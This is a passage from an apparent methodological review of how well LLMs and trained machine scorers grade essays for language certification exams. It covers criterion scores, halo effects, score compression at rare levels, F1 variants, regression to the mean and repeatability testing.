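On DREsS, the same model scored language half a point too low and content slightly too high, but its QWK was higher for language (0.46) than for content (0.39). The low agreement on content came mostly from errors on individual essays, and shifting all the scores by the same amount can't fix those. A provider therefore has to estimate the correction separately for each criterion.

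The researchers found that as few as five essays can show that a model scores grammar more harshly than humans do. Estimating the average difference to within 0.1 of a point requires around 150 essays, because the differences between model and human grammar scores have a standard deviation of about 0.63.

More detailed prompts improved overall scoring but worsened criterion scoring. The best model's QWK for the overall score rose from 0.53 to 0.60 when the prompt included the full rubric instead of a brief instruction. For criterion scores on ELLIPSE, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24 when the prompt described all six criteria in full instead of only naming them. The researchers suspect that so many instructions interfere with each other, but they didn't test this. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may handle long rubrics better.

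### When raters don't agree on the criterion

Criterion scores are harder to validate when human raters interpret a criterion differently. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) studied 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Experienced English teachers marked the reviews out of 10 on nine criteria, from choice of sources to academic vocabulary. Overall QWKs between the three raters who marked the most reviews were only 0.25 to 0.41. On coherence, the QWK was 0.51 for one pair and 0.09 for another.

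GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 did worse. When the researchers asked about each criterion in a separate prompt, the models' overall QWKs with the raters were between 0.04 and 0.24. The models looked much better on adjacent agreement. Llama 3 was within a point of one rater on 88% of scores, compared with 79% for the best pair of raters, even though its QWK with that rater was only 0.18. Llama 3's scores on each criterion had a standard deviation of about half a point, so they were usually close to its own average, which was close to the rater's.

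All three models did especially badly at scoring the use of connectors such as "however" and "therefore". With separate prompts, GPT-4o gave an average of 6.0, while the raters' averages ranged from 7.2 to 8.1, and its QWK with each rater was below 0.10. The raters' QWKs with each other on this criterion ranged from 0.17 to 0.40. Part of the problem may therefore be that the criterion is how well the writer uses connectors, but it doesn't describe the levels.

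Wang and colleagues, who had teaching and feedback in mind, conclude that the models' assessments are "reasonably good", but these scores would be too weak a basis for certification decisions. When human agreement is this low, exam providers should first improve the rubric and rater training for the criterion, because they can't show that a model measures something the raters don't agree on.

### Judging a candidate's profile

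*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* shows that the problem in the six-essay example also occurs with real models. The study used 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners. 80 raters had each scored the essays overall and on ten criteria. To obtain reference scores, the researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores were consistent on every criterion and adjusted the scores for those raters' severity. They then asked three models for a score on each criterion, in separate prompts, and for an overall score.

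In each cell of the table, the first figure is the rank correlation between the scorer's score for that criterion and the reference for it. The second is the correlation between the scorer's overall score and the same reference.

| Scorer | Complexity of language | Logic | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
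| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One rater, drawn at random for each essay | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score tracked the complexity of an essay's language more closely than its complexity score did. The same was true of single raters, though the difference was much smaller. This is because the overall reference score correlated between 0.98 and 0.99 with the reference score for each of these criteria, so almost any good measure of overall quality would also look like a good measure of logic. The raters scored each essay overall before scoring the criteria, which may have made their criterion scores more similar.

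The researchers propose to test whether a scorer finds what is unusually strong or weak in an essay, compared with the rest of the same essay. The method has four steps:

1. Put every criterion on a common scale by subtracting its mean across essays and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Average the results for each essay.
3. Subtract this average from the essay's score on each criterion.
4. Call the criterion a relative weakness if the result is at least one standard deviation below zero, and a relative strength if it is at least one above. The standard deviation is that of the same differences across all essays.

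Suppose an essay has standardized scores of 0.8 for task fulfilment, −0.7 for grammar, 0.3 for vocabulary and 0.8 for organisation. The average is 0.3, so grammar is 1.0 below it. If the difference between grammar and the average has a standard deviation of 0.6 across essays, grammar counts as a relative weakness. A machine that gave each essay the same standardized score on every criterion would identify no relative strengths or weaknesses.

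The researchers compared the scorers using a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding real weaknesses but penalizes false alarms more heavily. Flagging every criterion would score about 12. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 averaged 34, Llama and a single rater 31, and Qwen 28. For strengths, Llama averaged 36, a single rater 35, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen 32. These averages give little support to the paper's conclusion that models are better at finding weaknesses and humans at finding strengths, because the differences are small and the order depends on the model. Two raters together did better on average than any of the models.

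All of these scores are low, which is not surprising when the criteria measure so little beyond overall quality. With correlations of 0.98 or more, small errors in the reference can create or hide a relative weakness. The method is still a stricter test than correlation, and an exam provider can run it on existing data. It is most useful if the provider also measures how well two raters agree on the same profiles.

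### Do models show more halo than raters?

Scores on different criteria can correlate because the underlying skills are related or because of halo. To separate the two, Sunkavalli used a Rasch model, with a term for the difficulty of each criterion, to predict every score. If a scorer marks some essays above the prediction on every criterion and others below it on every criterion, the differences between actual and predicted scores correlate across criteria. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations.

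On the Brazilian essays, which are scored on five criteria, the twelve models' halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had planned to compare this with the halo of trained raters of American school essays, which was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one writing task and 0.26 on another. By that comparison, the models showed at least as much halo as the raters. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli also had eleven of the models score the American essays using the raters' criteria.

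| Task | Models, median | Models, range | The two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American task | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second American task | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no language model showed more halo than the rater with the higher halo figure. The raters' halo figures had also risen steeply, although their scores were unchanged. The only change was that the Rasch model now included the language models' scores. This probably put the raters at a disadvantage. With eleven language models and two raters, the estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the language models' scores. A rater who sincerely judges the essay to be better than those scores suggest will be above the prediction on every criterion, and the calculation counts this as halo.

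Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and notes that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result. A fairer test would estimate essay quality using scores from a separate group of raters. Until someone does this, a provider has no good reason to assume that either models or raters are less prone to the halo effect.

There is better evidence that scoring each criterion separately can reduce halo in a given model. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score 125 essays with a separate call for each criterion. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The test was exploratory, and the method needs five calls per essay instead of one. Wang and colleagues also found that separate prompts tended to bring models' scores closer to raters' scores. Some of that gain came from more lenient scoring. GPT-4o's average for coherence rose from 5.4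 to 6.1, which was closer to the raters' averages of between 7.1 and 7.9.

Lower halo doesn't guarantee better criterion scores, since adding random noise to each score would also weaken the correlations between them. In the profile study, GPT-4.1 received separate prompts, but its overall score still predicted the three criteria in the table better than its criterion scores did. Separate calls are a sensible default for a prompted LLM, but the provider still has to compare the model's scores on each criterion with raters' scores.

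### What happens inside the model

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the criteria in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a text and producing an answer. They used 25 open base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. The responses were short answers, e-mails and full essays.

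The researchers first took 26 good responses and had another language model spoil each one on a single criterion at a time, for example by adding grammatical errors. Two trained BESTEP raters correctly identified the spoiled criterion in all 104 versions. The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the original and spoiled versions to get a "direction" for each criterion. On the two longer tasks, these directions were partly separate. The similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary and −0.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On the short answers, the criteria had no clear directions of their own.

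They then added a direction to a model's activations while it scored a spoiled response. If the model used the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with spoiled grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction. The matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of its effect. Even for the most reliably measured quarter of the directions, the advantage was about 8%. A model can therefore contain information about separate criteria without using it separately when it scores.

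This could mean that the models merge criteria that the exam scores separately, or that they have learned patterns in human scores, including raters' halo effect. Huang and colleagues can't tell which, because the BESTEP responses had only overall human scores.

The experiment also differs considerably from a working exam. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts. The models' own scores had a median correlation of just 0.41 with the raters', although the result was much the same for the seven models that reached 0.6. Most importantly, the models gave one overall score, which good grammar and good vocabulary should both raise, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model scored grammar alone. Larger models trained to follow instructions may also behave differently.

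Some providers design the scorer to avoid the problem. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing into component skills, and each rating from a language model affects the final score only through the skill it belongs to. Each component's contribution is therefore measurable, but the provider still has to show that a rating for coherence, for example, reflects coherence.

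### What to report for each criterion

An outside review of New Zealand's automated writing scores by NZCER (2026) gives a useful model for presenting results. For each element of the rubric, it includes a full table of human against machine scores and a comparison of how the two sets of scores are distributed. A validation study for a certification exam should report the following for every criterion:

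- QWK between two raters and between machine and rater, on the same essays and with confidence intervals.
- The mean and standard deviation of human and machine scores. These show whether low agreement comes from harsh marking, as with grammar on ELLIPSE, or from errors on individual essays.
- The correlations between criteria, for raters and for the machine, and the correlation of each machine score with the raters' scores on the other criteria.
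- Agreement on profiles, after subtracting each essay's own average, with the agreement between two raters for comparison.
- For a prompted LLM, whether it scored the criteria together or in separate calls, and how much of the rubric it received.
- The number of candidates whose result changes when the machine's criterion scores go through the exam's actual weights and minimum marks.

The provider can also test this directly by adding grammatical errors to a set of essays, as in the BESTEP study. Raters and the machine would score both versions on every criterion, and the provider would compare how far their scores drop. The raters' scores are necessary because it is hard to change only one criterion. A misspelled word, for example, can look like a poor choice of vocabulary. If the raters' scores drop by two points for grammar and barely change on the other criteria, while the machine's drop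 by half a point on all four, the machine's grammar score isn't measuring grammar separately.

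## Checking the rare top and bottom scores

Few candidates for a certification exam score at the top or bottom of its scale. People tend to register when they expect to reach the level they need, so absolute beginners seldom take the exam, and few learners ever write at C2. LANGUAGECERT's academic test reports levels from A1 to C2, but most of its candidates score between B1 and C1, according to Coniam and colleagues. Machine-learning researchers call this uneven spread class imbalance. Machine scorers are often least accurate on the few essays at the ends, and scoring all of them wrongly hardly lowers the usual measures of agreement.

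### Why scorers avoid the ends of the scale

Training reduces a model's average error, which depends mostly on the common levels. In the worked example with 100 essays, the rater gave 22 essays a 4 and three a 5. Suppose a new essay has features, such as rare words and complex sentences, that are three times as common in level-5 essays as in level-4 essays. Because level 4 has about seven times as many essays, the odds of a 5 against a 4 are 3 × 3/22, or 0.41 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. A model that picks the most probable level therefore gives the essay a 4, and one that predicts a single number gives it the average, 4.29, which also rounds to 4.

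Giving every such essay a 4 makes the fewest errors, because a 4 is correct for 71 out of 100 of them. But the writers of the other 29 deserved the top level and don't get it.

Models trained to minimize squared error produce scores that vary less than human scores, by a predictable amount. The predictions with the lowest squared error have a standard deviation equal to the human scores' standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between predicted and human scores. If the correlation is 0.8, the predictions spread only 80% as widely as the human scores. An imperfect model trained this way will therefore normally show some score compression, even if its developers made no mistake.

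Prompted LLMs also often avoid the highest and lowest scores, in essay scoring and elsewhere. They haven't learned how common each level is in the exam, so the rarity of those scores can't fully explain why. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier research in which language models acting as judges avoided extreme ratings.

### What weighted F1 hides

Calculating results separately for each level shows the problem directly. Recall is the share of essays belonging at a level that the machine puts there. Precision is the share of essays the machine puts at a level that belong there. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low. The figures for the machine in the worked example are as follows.

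| Rater's level | Essays | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |

The machine never gives a 1 or a 5, so its recall at both levels is zero. Macro F1, the plain average of the five F1 figures, is 0.43. Weighted F1, which weights each figure by its level's share of the essays, is 0.67.

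| Machine | QWK | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine in the example | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| The same machine with only the seven extreme essays corrected | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| A machine that is perfect at levels 2 to 4 but never gives a 1 or a 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Correcting the scores of seven essays doubles macro F1 but adds only 0.09 to weighted F1. The last machine would look excellent on QWK and weighted F1, even though it never gives the top score. Researchers often report weighted F1 for skewed data, as Azurmendi and colleagues did for the Basque exam, but rare levels have so little weight in it that failure on them barely lowers the result. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of how language models classify software requirements, uses macro F1 as its main measure for this reason.

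Accuracy and weighted F1 can be close even when a model never uses some levels. In the worked example, exact agreement is 0.69 and weighted F1 is 0.67, although the machine never uses two of the five levels. *Beyond the Score* (2025) tested language models on three collections of essays, found accuracy and F1 close together, and concluded that the models did not over-predict any single level. That conclusion would be unsafe if the F1 was weighted. On essays from a Cambridge English exam, one model in the study had an accuracy of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.62 but a QWK of only 0.16.

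Macro F1 ignores the size of an error, so it treats a level-5 essay scored 1 the same as one scored 4. Wilkens and colleagues note that F1 and exact agreement in general have this weakness, and that QWK and correlation have the opposite one. A validation study needs both kinds of measure, along with recall at each level.

### How little three or four essays can show

The recall of zero at level 1 is based on four essays. If the machine's true recall at that level is p, the probability that it misses all four is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.60. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0 to 60%. For the three essays at level 5, it is 0 to 71%. If the machine had scored two of the four level-1 essays correctly, the interval would be 7% to 93%.

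The bootstrap fails here because every resample of four missed essays contains only missed essays. The resulting interval runs from 0 to 0, which gives a false impression of certainty. Researchers should use an exact binomial interval, as in the calculation above.

This uncertainty also affects macro F1. If the machine got one of the three level-5 essays right, its macro F1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.53. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), which faced the same problem with rare medical categories, calls macro averages unstable and relies mainly on a measure that counts every case equally. For an exam, such a measure would have the original problem of depending mostly on the common levels. It is better to report the recall at each level with the number of essays and the interval.

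Measuring recall at one score level to within ten percentage points takes about 96 essays at that level if recall is near 50%. If 3% of candidates write at level 5, a random sample would need about 3,200 essays to include that many. A provider can instead add extra essays from the extremes, preferably chosen using scores from raters who didn't contribute to the reference scores. Recall from such a sample is still valid because it is calculated only from the essays at one level.

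Precision depends on how common the neighbouring levels are. Suppose a machine correctly gives a 5 to half of all level-5 essays and wrongly gives a 5 to 5% of level-4 essays. In a test set with 100 essays at each of these levels, it gives a 5 to 50 level-5 essays and 5 level-4 essays, for a precision of 91%. Among 1,000 ordinary candidates, with 30 at level 5 and 220 at level 4, it gives a 5 to 15 level-5 candidates and 11 level-4 candidates, for a precision of 58%. F1 includes precision, so a balanced test set inflates F1 on rare levels.

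### When regression to the mean looks like compression

Researchers usually look for compression by grouping essays by human score and comparing the machine's average in each group. This method exaggerates compression because some of the essays with the highest human scores happened to get a generous reading, and a second rater would score that group lower on average. A second rater would also score the lowest group higher on average, since some of those essays happened to get a harsh reading. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

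In the worked example, the estimated variance of the true scores is 0.606, or 80% of the variance of the rater's scores. On average, true scores are therefore only about 80% as far from the mean of 2.94 as the rater's scores. Essays that the rater gave a 5 have an average true score of about 4.6, and those given a 1 average about 1.4. Even a machine that always gave the true score would appear to compress the scores by about 0.4 points at each end. The machine in the example gives these essays 4 and 2, so only about 0.6 of its one-point gap from the rater's scores at each end is real compression.

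With two independent raters, a provider can separate the two effects:

1. Group the essays by the first rater's score.
2. In each group, calculate the average score from the second rater and from the machine.
3. Compare these two averages. The second rater's errors had no part in forming the groups, so regression to the mean affects both averages alike. If the machine's average is still closer to the middle of the scale, the compression is real.
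4. Swap the raters and repeat.

In Sunkavalli's study, the language models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, on a scale from 0 to 1000. These essays have no second human score, so he ran the check on four American writing tasks that do. On two of them, the compression was real for all eleven models. As essays improved, the models' scores fell behind the second rater's, by a median of 0.72 points on a task with a five-point range and 3.28 points on one with a twelve-point range. The third task showed no compression. On the fourth, which asked for long stories, most models spread strong and weak essays further apart than the raters did. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Brazilian figures as upper bounds on compression. Compression seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a provider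 has to test for it on its own essays.

### Compression in trained scorers

The LANGUAGECERT scorer gave a narrower range of scores than the human raters. On the task about a graph or table, the human totals had a standard deviation of 6.2 and ran from 1 to 32, while the machine's had a standard deviation of 5.4 and ran from 4 to 28. The figures for the essay task were almost the same. The human and machine averages differed by less than half a point, so comparing averages alone would not reveal the machine's narrower range.

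The machine's standard deviation is 86% of the human one, and its rank correlation with the human scores is 0.87. These two figures would be about equal for predictions that minimize squared error, so the machine's range is about as narrow as its accuracy would suggest. If the rank correlation is treated as an ordinary one, scripts with a human score of 30 would get roughly 26 to 27 from the machine on average, though part of that gap is regression to the mean. Yet scripts with a machine score of 26 would have an average human score of about 26.5. The machine's scores are therefore roughly right on average for the scripts that receive them, but too low for most of the best writers.

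The machine gave no script on either task more than 28, so none of the 2,394 candidates could have met a university requirement of 29 on the machine's score alone. The weakest writing is also a problem, because the developers remove blank scripts, scripts scored zero and scripts with fewer than 85 different words before training. The model therefore trains on even fewer very weak texts than the exam produces.

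Fine-tuned LLMs can also compress scores toward the middle. In Gayed's test on 12,100 TOEFL essays, the model correctly classified 85% of the medium essays, 73% of the high ones and 58% of the low ones. It rated 60% of the essays medium, compared with 54% in the official scores. Its raw scores ranged from 0.5 to 5, nearly the whole scale, but 79% were between 2.5 and 4, and many low essays scored just high enough to count as medium.

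In the TCF study by Wilkens and colleagues, even the balanced sample contained only 2,040 essays at C2, or 7%. Soft labelling, the best of the eight systems overall, placed about 56% of these C2 essays at C1 and 40% at C2. The table compares its F1 at each level with the plain encoder's.

| System and reference | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder, two raters | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
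| Soft labelling, two raters | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Soft labelling, 9 to 55 raters | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

On the two-rater essays, the plain encoder was better at C2 and soft labelling was better at B2 and C1. Soft labelling also had the higher macro F1 (0.59 against 0.57), so a provider choosing a system by its averages would have picked the one that was worse at recognizing the best writers.

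The improvement at C2 on the essays with many raters suggests that many of the two-rater labels were wrong. Wilkens and colleagues think raters find C2 especially hard to judge consistently, partly because the European framework describes it in so little detail. For some skills, the framework has no C2 description and refers to C1 instead.

Ordinary errors by human raters also make a machine look worse at a rare level than at a common one. Suppose 200 essays are truly C1 and 50 are truly C2, and raters mistake 10% of each group for the other. The C2 label then goes to 45 real C2 essays and 20 real C1 essays. A perfect machine would agree with only 45 of these 65 labels, a recall of 69%. At C1 it would agree with 180 of 185 labels, or 97%.

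Better labels may explain only part of the change. The essays with many raters follow the real mix of candidates, and F1 depends on how common each level is. This might also explain why the results at A1 and A2 fell. If C2 made up 5% of the 961 essays, its F1 would be based on about 48 texts.

Wilkens and colleagues also had 308 essays annotated by hand for language errors. The machine tended to rate A1 and A2 essays too high when they had fewer vocabulary and spelling errors, and C2 essays too low when they had more. Better labels wouldn't fix these misratings, which suggest that the machine relies too much on the number of errors to identify the lowest and highest levels. However, the finding comes from only 28 essays at A1 and 24 at C2.

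### Compression in prompted models

The 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested on American pupils' essays compressed scores, rarely giving the highest or lowest ones. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that raters had scored that high, and a 1 to only 8% of the 79 that raters had given a 1. Regression to the mean can't explain figures this low, since the human raters agreed well with each other on these essays. Kimi-K2.6 scored only 0.01 points below the raters on average, but it compressed scores as much as the other models. The newest models in the study, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, scored just 50 essays. If the mix of levels was the same, only seven or eight of these would have had extreme scores, too few to show whether newer models do better.

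Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. They had three GPT and three Llama models score essays from two American writing tasks and 1,917 essays by university students learning English, using the rubrics for each. In general, the models scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and the gap between model and human scores changed roughly linearly as the human score rose. The researchers read the essays with the largest gaps and found that many of the weak ones were short and undeveloped but readable, and the models gave them credit for addressing the task. The best essays often contained small spelling or punctuation errors, which human raters overlooked and the models penalized. Rangel and Davalos's results fit this account. Their raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the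 median model, so the models gave less credit for length.

The size of the effect in Mathew and colleagues' study is uncertain because they grouped the essays by one rater's scores and then compared the models' scores with those same scores. The two human raters' scores on the American tasks had a correlation of 0.72. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the second rater's average for each group would be 28% closer to the mean than the first rater's, so a human would seem to compress scores too. The pattern also varied, and on one task most models scored below the raters at nearly every level, which is severity more than compression.

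There is less evidence on language exams. *Comparing English Essay Scoring* had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 score 1,244 essays from the Cambridge Learner Corpus, a collection of exam scripts by learners of English. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.58, and the largest systematic differences were at the ends of the scale. The study used a Bland–Altman analysis, which compares the difference between two scores with their average instead of with the human score. This avoids much of the problem with grouping, because the differences show no overall trend when both scorers' scores are equally spread. Random errors in the human scores can still create a trend by increasing the spread of those scores.

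More recent models showed the same pattern on university essays, though these weren't written for a language exam. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which the University of Cambridge (2026) announced in May, compares official marks for 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities with marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models marked essays with an official 75 several points too low and essays with an official 50 several points too high. The spread of their marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model. Some included the expected distribution of marks, and some also told the model to avoid bunching marks in the middle. The compression remained even with the best prompts, and averaging the three models' marks didn't remove it, because they all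 erred in the same direction.

Part of the gap at 50 and 75 is again regression to the mean. The narrower spread of the models' marks is stronger evidence, but it isn't always a fault. At Nottingham, the combined models had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with the human marks, so the marks with the lowest squared error would have had about half the human spread. Claude's marks had 82% of the human spread. Spreading them further would probably have increased the errors unless Claude also became better at telling good essays from bad.

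### Remedies and their costs

A remedy for scoring errors at a given level is worthwhile only if important decisions depend on that level. French nationality requires B2, so an applicant for nationality loses nothing if the model scores a C2 essay as C1. But a multi-year residence permit requires A2, so a model that scores A1 essays as A2 passes candidates who should fail.

The simplest remedy for a trained model is oversampling, which means repeating the rare essays in the training data. Class weights, which make each rare essay count for more in the loss, have much the same effect. To give every level in the worked example equal influence, a level-5 essay would need 15 times the weight of a level-3 essay. The model would then treat all levels as equally common, and the essay with features three times as common at level 5 would get a 5. In the live exam, that score would be wrong for 71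 out of 100 such essays. This weighting makes sense only if denying someone a deserved 5 is at least 2.4 times as bad as giving an undeserved one. Heavy weights also magnify mistakes in the labels, and a model can memorize three essays if training repeats them often enough.

An ordinal loss accounts for the order of the levels. One common version replaces the choice among levels with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the essay is above level 1 and whether it is above level 2. The model learns from every essay on every question, so it has more training data for the top and bottom levels. The loss also discourages large errors, but it doesn't correct for the rarity of those levels, and a loss that penalizes errors by their distance from the correct level can push the model's scores even further toward the middle.

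Moving the thresholds between levels, for example by starting level 5 at 4.25 instead of 4.5, takes little work and no retraining. It can help when strong essays get higher raw scores than others but fall just short of the boundary. Gayed's low essays may be a similar case, with raw scores that are lower than others but just above the boundary for a low level. Lowering a boundary also promotes some essays that don't deserve it, and the developer needs enough essays at the rare level to decide where to set the boundary.

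By the same rough calculation as before, rescaling LANGUAGECERT's machine scores to the human mean and standard deviation would raise the highest machine score from 28 to about 30 and the typical error only from 3.1 to 3.2 points. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to adjust each model's scores on the Brazilian exam. Adding a constant to the scores cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, and also changing their spread cut it to 154. More flexible methods need more data. Equipercentile mapping, which matches the two sets of scores rank by rank, followed chance patterns in the 100 essays too closely and cut the error only to 178.

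Moving thresholds and rescaling both need scores with decimals. The machine in the worked example gives 25 essays the same whole-number score, a 4. Three of them deserve a 5, but a provider could correct those three only by raising all 25, including the 16 that deserve a 4.

If the model can't distinguish the best essays from the good ones, it needs more examples. Raters can score more real essays, or a generative model can write synthetic ones. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) describes the evidence for synthetic data as mixed and examines when moving the threshold would be enough. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) cites one study in which 1,200 essays written by the model DeepSeek-V3 improved a scoring model, and another in which synthetic answers were sometimes as useful for training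 as real ones, depending on the task and the amount of data. *Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models* (2026) found that adding synthetic answers helped a model that scores school science explanations recognize rare, sophisticated reasoning. It also recommends that experts check whether synthetic answers still show the skill being tested.

Synthetic essays differ from real ones. For example, a model asked to write like a beginner may insert tidy, isolated errors that real beginners don't make. *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (2026) warns that synthetic essays can distort a scorer and leave it no better, or worse, at scoring real essays. The test set should therefore contain only real essays.

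For prompted models, scored examples have helped more than elaborate procedures. *MADRAG* (2026) tested several methods on American essays that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible score on some criterion. Finding similar essays that raters had already scored and adding them to the prompt brought the model's scores closer to the extremes. Having several copies of the model debate the score helped much less, and dividing the work among them without examples made the results worse on one task. But the test measured only how close the model came to the extreme score. A program that gave only extreme scores could do well on it, so a provider should also count how often the examples lead the model to give ordinary essays extreme scores.

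The remaining option is to refer difficult essays to raters. If the machine never gives a 5, the provider has to refer essays with lower scores to find the ones that may deserve it. In the worked example, referring every essay the machine scored 2 or 4 would catch all seven extreme essays, but raters would have to read 55 of the 100. With decimal scores, the provider could refer only the few highest- and lowest-scoring essays.

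Another approach refers essays when the machine is uncertain. The models in *Beyond the Score* produce a set of plausible scores for each essay instead of a single one. On TOEFL essays, one Llama model's sets averaged 1.29 levels and contained the human score 89% of the time. An exam could refer every essay whose set has more than one level. However, sets that contain the human score for most essays may still miss it at the top and bottom levels. In the worked example, sets that missed the right score only for the seven extreme essays would still contain it 93% of the time, so a provider has to check each level separately.

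Even when the other rater is human, an exam can't rely on ordinary adjudication to catch these errors. In the TCF, a machine that scores a C2 essay as C1 is off by only one level, which isn't enough to bring in a third rater.

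## Testing severity, repeatability and the pass mark

Suppose a machine scores the same essay ten times and gives it 9 out of 20 every time. The exam's raters would give it 11, and the pass mark is 10. The machine is consistent but two marks more severe than the raters, so the candidate wrongly fails. An exam provider has to test repeatability, severity and pass-or-fail decisions separately, because a machine can do well on one and badly on another. Correlation doesn't measure severity, and QWK doesn't take the pass mark into account.

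Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of twelve prompted LLMs covers severity, repeatability and the pass mark. He preregistered his hypotheses and main analyses, which means he wrote them down before collecting data. This keeps researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. The models were six versions of Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Meta's Llama and one of Qwen. They scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays by American pupils. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

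Sunkavalli worked alone. Neither essay collection comes from a language certification exam. The Brazilian essays have one human score each, from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who the raters were. The American essays are a better test because two trained raters scored each one. All twelve models are now out of date, and a cap on answer length kept them from writing out their reasoning before scoring. The audit is therefore a better guide to how scoring goes wrong, and how to test for it, than to how harshly a current model would score.

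### Does the machine repeat its own score?

An encoder with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeatability is mainly a concern with generative models. Sunkavalli measured it as the share of the variation in a model's scores that comes from differences between essays rather than between calls. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed the average of two. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting of 0.7. At temperature 0, the six cheapest models reached 0.90 to 1.00 with one call. Changing the temperature moved each model's average score by at most 9 points out of 1000.

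Averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but hardly more accurate. The harshest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored essays 189 points too low on average. With three calls per essay, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 243 points. If its scores varied between calls as much as the average model's did, averaging an unlimited number of calls would reduce that error only to about 242 points. Adding 189 points to every three-call score would reduce it to about 153.

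Sunkavalli had predicted that averaged scores would be about as accurate as a second human rater's. On three of the four American tasks, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two raters (0.85 versus 0.63 points on the first task, for example).

A model can also have a repeatable average without ranking essays consistently. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models score 67 Italian psychology essays three times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's marks averaged 2.84, 2.82 and 2.75 points above the human marks in the three runs, on a 30-point scale. But each model's three runs produced quite different rankings of the essays. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was between 0.13 and 0.42 for the five models' total marks. Three unrelated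 rankings would give a W of about 0.33 on average.

This is probably because each model gave nearly every essay almost the same mark. The standard deviation of each model's averaged marks was less than one point, so small changes between runs could reorder the essays. The human marks were also close together, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and Gaggioli and colleagues couldn't calculate how well the two raters agreed. Repeatability would probably be better in a certification exam with a wider range of candidates.

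### Separating the sources of error

Repeating one prompt with one model can't show whether another reasonable prompt or model would give a different score. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, estimates how much each part of a scoring procedure contributes to the variation in scores. Ideally, every model scores every essay several times, with several equivalent wordings of the prompt. A statistical model then divides the variation among the essays, models, wordings and repetitions. Sunkavalli used one wording for the Brazilian essays, and the variation was divided as follows.

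| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their tasks | 60% |
| Some models are harsher overall than others | 17% |
| Models disagree about which essays or tasks deserve more | 15% |
| The same model's score changes between calls | 8% |

These shares give two coefficients. Overall harshness doesn't affect how candidates rank, so the coefficient for ranking them with one call to one model is 60/(60 + 15 + 8), or 0.72. With a fixed pass mark, harshness also counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.60.

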